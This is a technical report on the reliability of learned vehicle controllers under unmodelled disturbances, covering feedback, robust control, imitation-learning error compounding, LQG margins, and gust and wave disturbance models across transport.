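# Reliability of learned controllers in transport under unmodelled disturbances

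## Control loops, disturbances and learned controllers

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a function that turns observations of a vehicle and its surroundings into control actions such as steering angles, brake pressures or motor speeds. Engineers fit it to data or train it by trial and error, whereas they would derive an older design from equations of motion. Learned controllers now drive cars on public roads and fly racing drones. All of them are subject to exogenous disturbances, which are influences outside their control, such as a gust, a patch of ice or a junction whose traffic lights have failed. A disturbance is unmodelled if its kind, size or timing was absent from the model, data or simulation that engineers used to build or check the controller. This report covers how vehicles behave under unmodelled disturbances and what anyone can establish about that behaviour beforehand.

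### Once round the loop

In a car that is automatically holding its lane on a motorway, a camera measures how far the car is from the centre of the lane, say 20 centimetres to the left. The controller calculates a small correction to the right, the steering motor acts, and the tyres push the car sideways. If a crosswind is also pushing the car, the camera's next measurement includes the combined effect of the correction and the wind. The controller does not need to measure the wind, because it steers a little more if the offset is still too large. This process is called feedback, and it is why ordinary vehicles tolerate many unmeasured disturbances.

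Control engineers write one trip round the loop as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

and Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review spanning control theory and machine learning, start from this equation. The letter k counts time steps. The state x(k) is the list of numbers that describes the vehicle at step k, for the car its offset, heading and speed. The input u(k) is the command, here the steering angle, and w(k) is the disturbance. The function f gives the next state from these three, and so describes the plant, which is the engineers' word for the physical system under control (the car on its tyres). The policy, usually written π, closes the loop by choosing the command from the state: u(k) = π(x(k)).

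Brunke and colleagues treat w as noise from a probability distribution, which supports claims that hold "with 99% probability". In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) fly a small drone through a mock canyon. They use the same equation but require w to lie inside a bounded set, the disturbance set, which supports claims that something will never happen as long as w stays inside it. In practice w also includes modelling errors. The drone team compute it as the gap between where the drone went and where a simplified model without disturbances predicted it would go, so a badly estimated mass contributes to w just as a gust does.

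In a simplified example, the car's offset in centimetres changes at every step by the correction plus the wind, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), and the controller corrects half of the offset it measures, u(k) = −0.5x(k). If a steady wind pushes the car 4 centimetres per step, the car settles 8 centimetres off centre, where the correction cancels the wind. A wind of 10 centimetres per step would hold it 20 centimetres off centre, provided the steering can correct by 10 centimetres per step. If the steering can correct by only 6, the car drifts a further 4 centimetres every step until it leaves the lane. The largest correction available is called the control authority, and a better policy cannot raise it.

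### Motion, sensing and situation

Wind, waves and loss of grip all affect the vehicle's motion. Wind adds a force whatever the driver does, while ice alters the plant's response to u, so the same steering angle has a different effect. Simulations do not always reflect this difference. Join and Fliess (2025), who argue for control theory over machine learning in *Avoidance of an unexpected obstacle without reinforcement learning*, tested a simulated wheeled robot with a random factor that raises or lowers its sideways speed by up to half. They suggest that the factor could represent a crosswind, among other things. But it multiplies the robot's existing motion, so it would have no effect on a robot with no sideways speed, whereas a crosswind would still push it. The factor looks more like a change of grip. Their controllers followed the path very well under this disturbance, but Join and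 Fliess did not test a learned controller for comparison.

Other disturbances corrupt sensing without directly affecting the vehicle's motion, such as spray on a lens, glare from a low sun, or a jammer that drowns out satellite-navigation signals with radio noise. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, cites heavy rain, fog and dust in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) as conditions that obscure cameras, and as a reason for carrying radar as well. Brunke and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming direct, if noisy, measurements of the state. Vehicles on the road cannot rely on that assumption, and a good controller does not protect against sensing errors. If the measured position is wrong by 30 centimetres, a perfect lane-keeper holds the car 30 centimetres from where it should be.

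Some disturbances change the right action even though the plant moves as f predicts and the sensors work. For example, the signals may have failed, the road may be closed, or another driver may be reversing up a slip road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle on fire ahead, where the lanes past it are physically clear but the car should turn round or take another route. No bound on w in an equation of motion captures that, so guarantees about motion do little to show that the controller will act correctly in these cases. A single storm can affect the vehicle's motion, its sensors and the traffic signals at once, through standing water, spray and a power cut.

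### Unusual size, unlisted kind, and faults

A disturbance can be stronger than the designer allowed for, such as a gust of 20 metres per second when the design assumed at most 15, or of a kind the designer never considered, such as a person shoving the vehicle. Widening the assumed range helps with the stronger gust, but a shove has no range to widen until someone models it. The canyon drone's software, for example, forecasts the disturbance over the next few steps from recent history, as a mean plus or minus three standard deviations. Hadjiloizou and colleagues regard wind gusts as well-behaved enough for this approach, if need be with a richer statistical description, but state that the framework does not natively support a person abruptly pushing the drone in flight.

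Controllers sometimes keep working outside the range their designers planned for. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that completed its fastest lap even though its measured forces, moments and motor speeds, which mostly stayed within 30% of the nominal model, at times went beyond that. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only completed laps can count as the fastest.

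A fault, by contrast, starts inside the vehicle, when a part stops meeting its specification. The racing team had a mild fault in their flexible camera mount, which let the camera's angle shift after knocks and repairs, so they had to re-estimate the angle from flight images. Within the control loop, faults and disturbances can be hard to distinguish, because a dragging brake and a crosswind both pull a car to one side. Engineers keep them separate because the remedies differ; for example, a duplicate brake circuit protects against a leak but doesn't help on ice.

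### How a controller learns

Imitation learning starts from recordings of an expert, usually a human driver, that pair each observation with the action the expert took. Training adjusts the function until its actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving model, states that systems trained this way remain brittle in rare, safety-critical situations, where examples are sparse.

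Reinforcement learning can work without the expert. The controller acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, for example positive for progress and negative for a collision. Training makes the actions that led to high total reward more likely. Waymo trains its driving software this way in simulation. Simulated crashes do no damage, so the controller can explore freely, but it is trained only on the physics that the simulator contains.

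*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared the two methods in one driving simulator while increasing the number of training scenes. Both kinds of model improved along regular curves, and the reinforcement-learning model ended with much lower collision and off-road rates and covered 99% of the distance to its goals. Both models were tested on new scenes in the simulator they were trained in, so the result applies to unfamiliar traffic but not to unfamiliar wind or grip.

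In practice developers mix the methods. NVIDIA first fits its model to examples and then applies reinforcement learning, which the company reports using to improve the model's written reasoning and how well that reasoning agrees with the model's actions. The canyon drone's training is also called reinforcement learning, but it minimises the distance between the network's command and that of a conventional backup controller, which is close to imitation.

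### Where the learning sits

Low-level control is the fast inner part of the loop, where software turns an estimate of the vehicle's state into motor, brake or steering commands. The MonoRace drone, from Delft University of Technology, uses a learned controller for this. Its network, three layers of 64 neurons trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. In April 2025 in Abu Dhabi, it beat the other AI teams and three human world champions in a knockout tournament, flying at up to 100 km/h. At that speed, the drone moves about 6 centimetres between commands. The team's most reliable network, a slower one, completed 88.4% of its 43 flights, and the team attributed most of the mishaps to development or hardware problems. For cars, *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller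 trained to hold a slide at the limit of grip on a one-tenth-scale model car.

In planning, the learned part proposes a trajectory, the path and speed the vehicle should follow next. Waymo says its cars work this way, and that a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. The company calls this layer a "hard backstop" and describes it as AI-based, so it is more than a short list of hand-written rules.

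End-to-end driving trains the whole system jointly, from camera images to vehicle motion, without hand-made interfaces between perception, prediction and planning. On 3 September 2026 Wayve (2026), a British company that takes this approach, began supervised rides in London with Uber. According to Free Press Journal's *Wayve, Uber Launch London’s 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (2026), Wayve says its system learns from experience and does not depend on traditional high-definition maps or hand-coded rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* (2026) reports that the companies had authorisation for 15 cars at launch, and that the operator briefly took control at an intersection during a press demonstration. The service has run for only a few weeks, with a safety driver in every car, so it provides almost no evidence yet about how the system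 handles disturbances.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo argues that single end-to-end systems introduce risks because even the best models still hallucinate and a car cannot undo a mistake and try again. Waymo plans to compete with Wayve in London, so its criticism calls for some caution. But NVIDIA, which has the opposite interest, also describes current end-to-end systems as fragile in rare situations. NVIDIA's model takes 99 milliseconds to produce a decision, during which a car at 30 metres per second covers about 3 metres.

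Traffic-signal control applies the same loop to a whole junction. The plant is the traffic, the command is the length of the green phase, and a disturbance might be a crash or a crowd leaving a stadium. In Beijing's Haidian district, an AI system adjusts the lights at 19 junctions, lengthening green by 1 to 15 seconds when queues build up. People's Daily Online's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026) reports that the system raised speeds by about 21% at 13 of them, but does not explain how the developers trained the model or made the comparison.

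Research papers describe their methods more clearly, but most report only simulations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports average delays 11–32% shorter than under an optimised conventional controller at one simulated junction, and lists robustness to changing demand among the things earlier work had not tested enough. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) also identifies demand outside the training set as a key obstacle to deployment. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the deployment of a related system, in which 67 learned controllers set speed limits along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. The system made about 35 million decisions in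 six months, and preliminary data showed a crash rate 26% lower.

### Robust control, operating domains and safety cases

In classical robust control, developed in the late 1970s and 1980s, an engineer specifies a model of the plant and a range of uncertainty covering both disturbances and errors in the model. The theory then yields one fixed controller that is guaranteed to keep the loop stable, and its performance above a stated level, as long as the disturbances and errors stay within that range. Stable means, roughly, that the state stays bounded or returns towards its target.

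The toy car illustrates such a guarantee. Suppose the wind never exceeds 4 centimetres per step in either direction and the car starts within 8 centimetres of the centre. The controller halves the offset to at most 4 centimetres and the wind adds at most 4, so the car never leaves the 8-centimetre band. This holds for every pattern of wind within the limit, including untested ones. At 5 centimetres per step the guarantee no longer holds, though the car may still stay in its lane. Design methods for real systems need more advanced mathematics. One well-known family limits the worst-case gain, which is the largest factor by which the loop can amplify a disturbance. Brunke and colleagues note that these design methods largely apply to linear systems, with extensions to nonlinear ones whose departure from linearity has a known bound.

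The guarantee then depends on who chooses the range, and how. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) explains that a tight bound leaves a learning system more freedom, while a bound that misses part of the real disturbance may let the system break its safety constraints. Reinforcement learning by itself provides no comparable guarantee. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that a system always satisfies, constraints that it satisfies with a stated probability, and constraints that training only encourages; a penalty for crashing is of the last kind.

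A complete automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Its developers state the range of conditions they intend it for largely in words, as an operational design domain (ODD) covering place, road, weather and traffic. Wayve's launch terms give the geographical part of an ODD, anywhere in London except the airports, although a human still supervises. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment; standards govern much of its content. If an ODD includes moderate rain, the developer must still decide how slippery the road may become and how much of the camera image may be hidden by spray, and justify both figures.

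## How an unfamiliar disturbance makes a learned controller fail

A car's policy and its actuators both limit how slippery a road can become before the car leaves its lane. A small calculation shows how each fails.

### A constant push on a lane-keeping car

The simplified lane-keeping car still corrects half of its offset x at every step (u = −0.5x), while a push w shifts the car. The offset is now in metres, the lane edge is 1.5 metres from the centre, and the steering can shift the car by at most 1 metre per step. A constant push still holds the car 2w off centre, as long as the steering can cancel the push.

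| Push per step | Offset after steps 1 to 5 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.78 | settles at 0.8 m |
| 0.8 m | 0.80, 1.20, 1.40, 1.50, 1.55 | settles at 1.6 m, outside the lane |
| 1.2 m | 1.20, 1.80, 2.10, 2.30, 2.50 | grows by 0.2 m per step |

With a push of 0.8, the offset converges, so the loop is stable in the engineer's sense, but the car is out of its lane from the fifth step. The steering still has a fifth of its range left, and a policy that corrected 80% of the offset would have held the offset at 1 metre, so the fault here is in the policy. A disturbance observer, which infers the push and cancels it, could do better still.

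With a push of 1.2 metres per step, the policy calls for a correction of 1.05 metres once the offset reaches 2.1 metres, but the steering can deliver only 1 metre. Engineers call this saturation. While the push lasts, the offset then grows at every step by 0.2 metres, the difference between the push and the correction. Full correction from the start would have kept the car in its lane one step longer.

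If this push stops after five steps, the car's offset falls to 1.5 metres and then 0.75, because it does not grow by itself. In other plants, deviations do grow by themselves. If the car's offset grew by half at every step, so that x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k), the same steering could not bring the car back from any offset above 2 metres, and a single gust that pushed it past that point would make the controller fail.

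A skidding car can be hard to bring back under control. *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) explains that a tyre's sideways force depends on its slip angle, the angle between where the tyre points and where it travels. The force rises with the angle, peaks near the friction limit and falls once the tyre slides. Braking and accelerating use up the same friction. Ice therefore reduces the force available to control the car just when it is needed, and steering further past the peak produces less force. From many skidding states, the car's motion carries it away from every equilibrium, including straight driving, unless the controller acts.

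All this applies to any controller. Learning adds ways to fail while the actuators still have plenty in reserve.

### States missing from the recordings

Training constrains a policy only where there are data. Suppose the recordings of the lane-keeping car never show an offset above 0.5 metres, and training returns the policy u = −0.5x + 0.2x³. Within the recorded range, the cubic term changes the command by at most 2.5 centimetres, so a test on similar drives would hardly reveal it. At 1.5 metres, the cubic term reduces the correction from 75 centimetres to 7.5, and beyond about 1.58 metres the policy steers outwards. Under a constant push of 0.4, the original policy held the car at 0.8 metres, but with the new policy the car leaves its lane at the tenth step.

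Researchers call such states out of distribution, meaning they differ from the training data in a way that affects the controller's behaviour. A neural network's errors there are less regular than a cubic's, but both occur because no recorded action determines the output.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a controller trained to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by imitating a near-optimal planning program. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so it never demonstrated what to do when right against one. The learned controller often got stuck in that position, and training it on more demonstrations did not help.

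### Small errors that compound

A learned controller can also reach unfamiliar states through its own mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the expected number of mistakes. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a wrong action in a state from the expert's own driving, and let T be the number of steps. If every mistake left the vehicle in familiar states, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. In the worst case, one mistake leads to states so unfamiliar that every later action is also wrong. Summing over the possible times of the first mistake gives about T²ε/2, and the paper proves an upper bound of T²ε. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if the vehicle stays in familiar states and about 50 in the worst case.

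Ross and colleagues point out that some problems do show the quadratic growth that the bound allows. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this growth to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake.

The theorem does not cover gusts, but a gust would put the vehicle into an unfamiliar state at once, however small the controller's error rate ε in ordinary driving. A very low ε is therefore weak evidence about what happens after a gust.

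Ross and colleagues tested the mechanism in a kart-racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. A human expert demonstrated the steering, providing about 1,000 examples per lap. A controller trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off, and extra laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike. The researchers then let the learned controller drive, recorded what the expert would have done in the states it reached, and retrained it on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds it never fell off. Both controllers were simple weighted sums of image colours, so the improvement came from the states in the training data. The controller's own mistakes led to those added states, and a gust may lead to states that the data doesn't cover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, in the worst case, asking the expert for more advice brings no gain.

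The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions such as steering and throttle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which the plant is stable and the expert acts smoothly, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator, relative to its error on the expert's data, grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof relies on demonstrations that fit two different plants, each with its own expert. Copying the expert closely enough to match the data destabilises one of the plants, and the learner has no way to identify which one it is controlling. In their simulation of such a problem, applying no control led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

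The same work proves that plain imitation succeeds if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path. It also finds that action chunking helps. A controller that uses chunking predicts several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also recommends chunking, together with exploratory data. Neither analysis includes a disturbance in its equation of motion. At ten commands per second, a chunk of eight actions lasts 0.8 seconds, and the controller cannot respond to a gust that arrives early in the chunk until the chunk ends. Chunking may therefore make gusts harder to handle, even though it reduces compounding error.

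### Broken cues and wrong models

A learned policy may choose the right action by relying on a cue that a disturbance makes unreliable. Ross and colleagues' kart controller computed its steering from the colours in an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Training gives weight to any pixel whose colour correlates with the expert's steering, whether it shows the edge of the track or the background. Similarly, drivers slow down when the road looks wet or white, and a policy trained on recordings of their driving may learn to rely on that appearance. Black ice on a clear morning looks much like dry asphalt, so such a policy would take the car into a bend too fast, even with a camera that works perfectly.

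Some controllers plan with a learned model of the vehicle, which tends to be least accurate in the situations where planning matters most. Suppose a tyre gives 1 kilonewton of sideways force per degree of slip up to 3 degrees and never gives more than 4 kilonewtons. A model fitted to gentle driving and extended in a straight line predicts 8 kilonewtons at 8 degrees, at least twice what the tyre can deliver. The error stays hidden until an emergency swerve, when the planner chooses a path that needs more force than the tyre can give. Optimisation can make this worse because it selects the commands that score best in the model, including those that score well only because the model is wrong.

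### Optimal for the assumed noise

More training on the assumed disturbance does not necessarily help. Control engineers learned this in 1978 from the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) regulator. For a linear plant with Gaussian noise in its motion and measurements, this controller provably minimises the expected sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. It estimates the state from the noisy measurements and multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain.

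Engineers wanted to know how wrong the plant model could be before such a loop became unstable. One measure is the gain margin, the factor by which the plant's response to commands can differ from the model. If the controller measures the whole state directly, the optimal regulator is guaranteed to keep the loop stable as long as the response is more than half the modelled value, at least in continuous time. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state.

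Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one command and one measurement. Let q be the weight on deviations and σ the intensity of the assumed disturbance, with control effort and measurement noise fixed at 1. Define f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The loop becomes unstable if the plant responds more strongly than the model by a factor above

1 + 1/(fd).

When q and σ are both 1, a response 5.6% stronger than modelled is enough to make the system unstable, and when both are 10,000, about 0.01% is enough. The margin shrinks as the designer assumes a stronger disturbance, which designers at the time often did in the hope of making their controllers less sensitive. The plant isn't especially difficult to control. According to the calculation in the note *doyle counterexample*, a simple conventional controller on the same plant tolerates any increase in response, and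 a fall to one third.

A wrong gain, unlike a push from outside, multiplies the controller's own commands, and the resulting error feeds back through the loop. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that learned controllers can also be vulnerable to this error. They optimised a controller with four adjustable numbers on a version of Doyle's plant, using only the reward and no built-in knowledge of the plant. The best controller performed about 8% worse than the true optimum, and the loop became unstable if the plant's response rose by 1.1% or fell by 3.7%. On this plant, stronger random disturbances during training narrowed the stability margin, while random changes to the plant's response widened it but somewhat reduced performance.

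They used linear controllers and calculated the expected reward exactly, whereas ordinary training estimates it from trials. The argument still applies to neural policies in one respect, because the LQG regulator is optimal among all controllers that use past measurements. A neural network trained to perfection on Doyle's problem would therefore match it and be just as fragile. A high reward under the assumed noise does not guarantee that a controller will tolerate a change in the plant. Doyle reached the same conclusion about LQG control, where designers have to test the margins of each design.

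The counterexample shows that neural policies have no guaranteed margin, not that their margins are usually thin. Venkataraman and Seiler ran training 25 times on a simplified flexible aircraft. The resulting controllers reached similar values of the training objective, but the change in the aircraft's response that they could tolerate ranged from about 1% to 31%. A neural policy with a wide margin in one state may also have a thin one in another, because the strength of its corrections can vary from state to state.

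### Three learned models under rising noise

Ali, Arrafi and colleagues (2026, *CAPE*) compared three learned models of a 1:43-scale car in simulated racing. The Deep Pacejka Model has a standard tyre formula built in. The Deep Dynamics Model estimates tyre and drivetrain coefficients from recent motion. Their own Enhanced Physics Model adds weight shift between the axles and actuator lag. They trained all three on the same data from one track and tested them on another.

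Each model was tested with five conventional controllers. PID and RISE steer from tracking errors alone. The other three are forms of predictive control, which uses the model to plan 15 steps (0.3 seconds) ahead, applies the first command and plans again. There were 11 noise levels, ranging from zero to 5% measurement noise and 10% random disturbance of the motion. Every level above zero also included a crosswind, a 20-millisecond steering delay, 5% extra mass and 10% less friction. The table shows how many of the 11 laps each combination of model and controller failed to finish, counted from Ali and colleagues' lap results.

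| Controller | Deep Pacejka | Deep Dynamics | Enhanced Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| RISE | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Nominal predictive | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Adaptive predictive | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Robust predictive | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Without noise, all 15 combinations finished the lap, so all would have passed a test in clean conditions. Under predictive control, the Deep Pacejka Model then failed in 18 of 33 runs, the Deep Dynamics Model in 12 and the Enhanced Physics Model in none. (The paper's text gives 19 for the Deep Pacejka Model, but its averaged lap times agree with 18.) The controller labelled robust, which stays farther from the track edge when its predictions go wrong, did worse than the nominal controller with two of the models.

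The experiment's design limits what can be concluded from these results. In the main comparison, each learned model also served as the simulated car, so the controller planned with nearly the same equations that moved the vehicle. The Enhanced Physics car may be easier to drive, although PID and RISE failed with it in 12 of 22 runs. A smaller trial tested wrong models more directly by having the controller plan with one model while another moved the car. When the models didn't match, the car strayed further from the racing line and crossed the track boundary, particularly in tight bends. Chance also affected the results, since some combinations failed at one noise level and finished at a higher one. The headline lap times under adaptive control, 5.82 seconds against 12.99 and 8.80, count every failed run as 15 seconds, so they mostly reflect failures. A 10% loss of friction is also much smaller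 than the loss a car would meet on ice.

None of those controllers was learned. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) compared a neural policy with a conventional geometric controller, which computes a drone's thrust and rotation from its position and attitude errors. They argue that earlier comparisons favoured reinforcement learning because the conventional controller often lacked tuning for the task's objective, data from the task or advance knowledge of the path. With equal access to all three, the two performed about equally in most tests. The neural policy recovered faster from a displaced start, while the geometric controller settled closer to the target. Both had been tuned on the kinds of start used in the tests, so the result is no reason to expect either to cope better with an unfamiliar gust.

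### When feedback makes up for a wrong model

However, feedback often works well even with a very poor model. In the lane example, if the steering moves the car m times as far as the designer expected, the loop stays stable for any m between 0 and 4. The learned controller in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines commands planned from a learned model with feedback on the remaining error. When the model of a car left out the slope of the road, the feedback provided most of the control. Join and Fliess simulated a robot that held its path even though its sideways response varied by up to half. One of their two designs goes further by replacing the model with a single unknown term and continually re-estimating it from recent measurements, though they have not proved that this version is stable.

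Such tolerance requires fresh measurements. If the lane policy acts on an offset measured one step earlier, the largest tolerable m falls from 4 to 2. With a delay of two steps it is about 1.24, and with three steps the loop is unstable even if the steering responds exactly as expected. A slow perception system can thus eliminate a margin that would be ample without the delay.

Stability may also be too weak a goal. If reduced grip halves the steering's effect, so that m = 0.5, the lane-keeping loop remains stable, but a push of 0.4 now holds the car 1.6 metres off centre, outside its lane. The correction must still act in the expected direction and have authority left, and neither is certain once the tyres slide. A learned policy must also produce an output that makes sense in the state the disturbance has produced.

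Training can greatly extend that range of states. Ilie and colleagues first trained a policy to race in simulation, where it learned to drift, and then trained it to recover from skids. They tested it from 294 loss-of-control states, including conditions more extreme than any in its training. It recovered 186.8% more often than a conventional path-tracking controller, and it also beat a predictive controller and a policy trained on recovery alone. Its advantage over the recovery-only policy came from the racing practice, not from exposure to a broader set of starting states. In 179 runs on a one-tenth-scale car, the policy beat the path-tracking controller from all three starting states tested. From a hard state where the path-tracking controller never recovered, the policy recovered half the time. The policy was given the vehicle's state, whereas a full-size car on ice would have to estimate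 how far it is sliding sideways while trying to recover.

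## How disturbances are modelled in each kind of transport

The failures described so far all depended on a specified disturbance, such as a steady push, Gaussian noise or a 10% loss of friction. Engineers specify disturbances in four main forms.

### Four forms of disturbance model

A bounded set specifies only the limits of a disturbance. For example, the wind on the lane-keeping car might be limited to |w(k)| ≤ 4, in centimetres per step. The set does not describe how often the wind comes near that limit or what happens beyond it. Because the set includes even a wind that always reverses at the worst moment, a controller designed for it may be more cautious than real weather requires.

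A probability distribution also specifies how often disturbances of different sizes occur. Suppose w is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. A push then exceeds 4 in one direction or the other on 4.6% of steps, or about once every two seconds at ten steps per second. This repeatedly violates the bound that the lane-keeper's guarantee relies on.

A distribution for the disturbance at a single step does not specify how the disturbance changes over time. With the same distribution of wind pushes, the lane-keeping car's offset has a standard deviation of 2.3 centimetres if a new push is drawn at every step and 4 centimetres if one push is drawn and held for the whole journey.

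A spectrum captures this difference by dividing the disturbance's variance among frequencies, from slow swells to rapid buffeting. It omits phase, which is how the components line up in time, so a single sharp gust and a long, even rumble can have the same spectrum. Engineers usually make up for the missing phase by assuming that the disturbance is Gaussian and stationary (its statistics stay constant).

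The fourth form is a catalogue of scenarios, each with parameters, such as "a car cuts in 20 metres ahead, travelling 5 metres per second slower". A catalogue can include closed roads and reversing drivers as well as forces. It leaves out whatever its compilers did not think of, and a bare list does not show how often each scenario occurs.

### Gusts and turbulence

Aviation has the longest practice. American airworthiness rules of 1934 assumed a sharp-edged gust, which the aircraft met at full strength at once, and ignored the aircraft's own motion. Measurements of airspeed and acceleration in flight later led to the rounded "one-minus-cosine" gust that the rules still use. The FAA's *Dynamic Gust Loads* (2014), guidance from the American aviation regulator, gives its speed after the aircraft has flown a distance s into it as

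U(s) = (Uds/2) · [1 − cos(πs/H)], for s between 0 and 2H.

H is the distance over which the gust builds to its peak, and the peak speed is

Uds = Uref · Fg · (H/350)^(1/6),

with H in feet. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Gust and turbulence loads*, sets Uref at 56 feet per second at sea level. Fg is a factor of at most 1 that depends on the aircraft's design and altitude. If Fg is 0.8 and H is 100 feet, the peak is 36 feet per second, or 11 metres per second, and the gust reaches half of that after 50 feet. A gust that builds over 350 feet peaks at 45 feet per second. Designers have to try enough values of H between 30 and 350 feet to find the worst case for each load on the structure.

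The FAA bases Uref on gusts that occur once in 70,000 flight hours, so it is not a physical maximum. In the model, each gust blows equally across the whole wingspan, so none hits one wing alone.

For longer encounters the rules use a spectrum. Two are standard, and for gusts along the flight path they are

Dryden: Φ(Ω) = σ² · (2L/π) / [1 + (LΩ)²]

von Kármán: Φ(Ω) = σ² · (2L/π) / [1 + (1.339LΩ)²]^(5/6).

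Here σ is the standard deviation of the gust speed, Ω is the spatial frequency in radians per metre, and L is a length scale, roughly the size of the large eddies. The two spectra nearly agree for large eddies. For small eddies, a tenfold rise in frequency cuts the Dryden spectrum by a factor of 100 and the von Kármán spectrum by a factor of only 46. *Physics Informed Reconstruction of Four-Dimensional Atmospheric Wind Fields Using Multi-UAS Swarm Observations* (2026) notes that von Kármán's slower decline matches measured spectra better.

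The Dryden model is still used because it is easy to simulate: a simple filter turns random numbers into gusts with exactly the Dryden spectrum. For a drone hovering in a wind of 8 metres per second, with a turbulence length scale L of 67 metres and ten steps per second, the filter keeps 98.8% of the previous along-wind gust speed at each step and adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 15% of σ, the standard deviation of the gust speed.

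The length scale, L, matters as much as the choice of formula. The rule for large aeroplanes fixes L at 2,500 feet, or 762 metres. Near the ground, military specifications use L = h/(0.177 + 0.000823h)^1.2 for gusts along the wind, where L and the altitude h are in feet. This gives about 67 metres at a height of 10 metres. With that value, the von Kármán spectrum has almost three times the power of Dryden's for gusts about 4 metres long, and gusts of that size disturb a small drone much more than an airliner.

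Conventions also differ for the length scale of vertical gusts. *Distributionally Robust Density Control with Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2024) sets it equal to the altitude, while *Assessment of low-altitude atmospheric turbulence models for aircraft aeroelasticity* (2019) sets it to half the altitude. Each convention has its own version of the formula, and an engineer who uses the length scale from one with the formula from the other will model eddies at twice or half the correct size.

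Both spectra come from work on large aircraft. *Spatio-Temporal Wind Modeling for UAV Simulations* (2019) reports good agreement for smaller unmanned aircraft as well. But *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (Huang, 2026) points out that the usual versions are stationary and Gaussian and lack organised structures such as vortices and gust fronts, which are present in real wind near the ground.

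Huang tested in simulation whether the realism of the training wind matters to a learned controller. Huang trained each neural policy in one of five kinds of wind, from still air and one-minus-cosine gusts to a detailed simulation of airflow near the ground, and then flew it in all five. The policies performed similarly, though the one trained on one-minus-cosine gusts did best in every test wind. Control authority limited robustness more than the realism of the training wind did. In the main test, a powerful racing drone held its position, so the results may not apply to an underpowered aircraft or one landing behind a building. The ranking was the same, however, on a 27-gram drone.

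A learned controller also undermines a shortcut in the certification method, because the shortcut assumes a linear aircraft and a neural policy is generally nonlinear. For a linear aircraft, engineers can multiply the turbulence spectrum by the squared response at each frequency and integrate to obtain the typical load, without simulating gusts. The eCFR text requires a realistic or conservative account of nonlinearities in any automatic system included in the analysis, and for major nonlinearities the FAA normally expects explicit simulation over time. The results then depend on phase information, which the spectrum lacks.

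### Waves, slippery rails and rough roads

Naval architects also use spectra. A common one for the open ocean is the Pierson–Moskowitz spectrum of 1964, fitted to records from weather ships in the North Atlantic:

S(ω) = (0.0081g²/ω⁵) · exp[−0.74(g/(Uω))⁴],

where ω is the wave frequency in radians per second, g is gravity and U is the wind speed about 20 metres above the sea. A wind of 15 metres per second gives a significant wave height (the average of the highest third) of 4.8 metres, with most energy in waves about 11 seconds apart. A ship heading into those waves at 10 metres per second meets one about every 7 seconds, so the disturbance that its autopilot has to handle depends on its own speed.

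The formula assumes that the wind has blown for long enough, over enough open water, for the waves to stop growing, so it fits badly in a sheltered strait or during the first hours of a storm. If the sea surface is also Gaussian, roughly one wave in 3,000 is more than twice the significant wave height.

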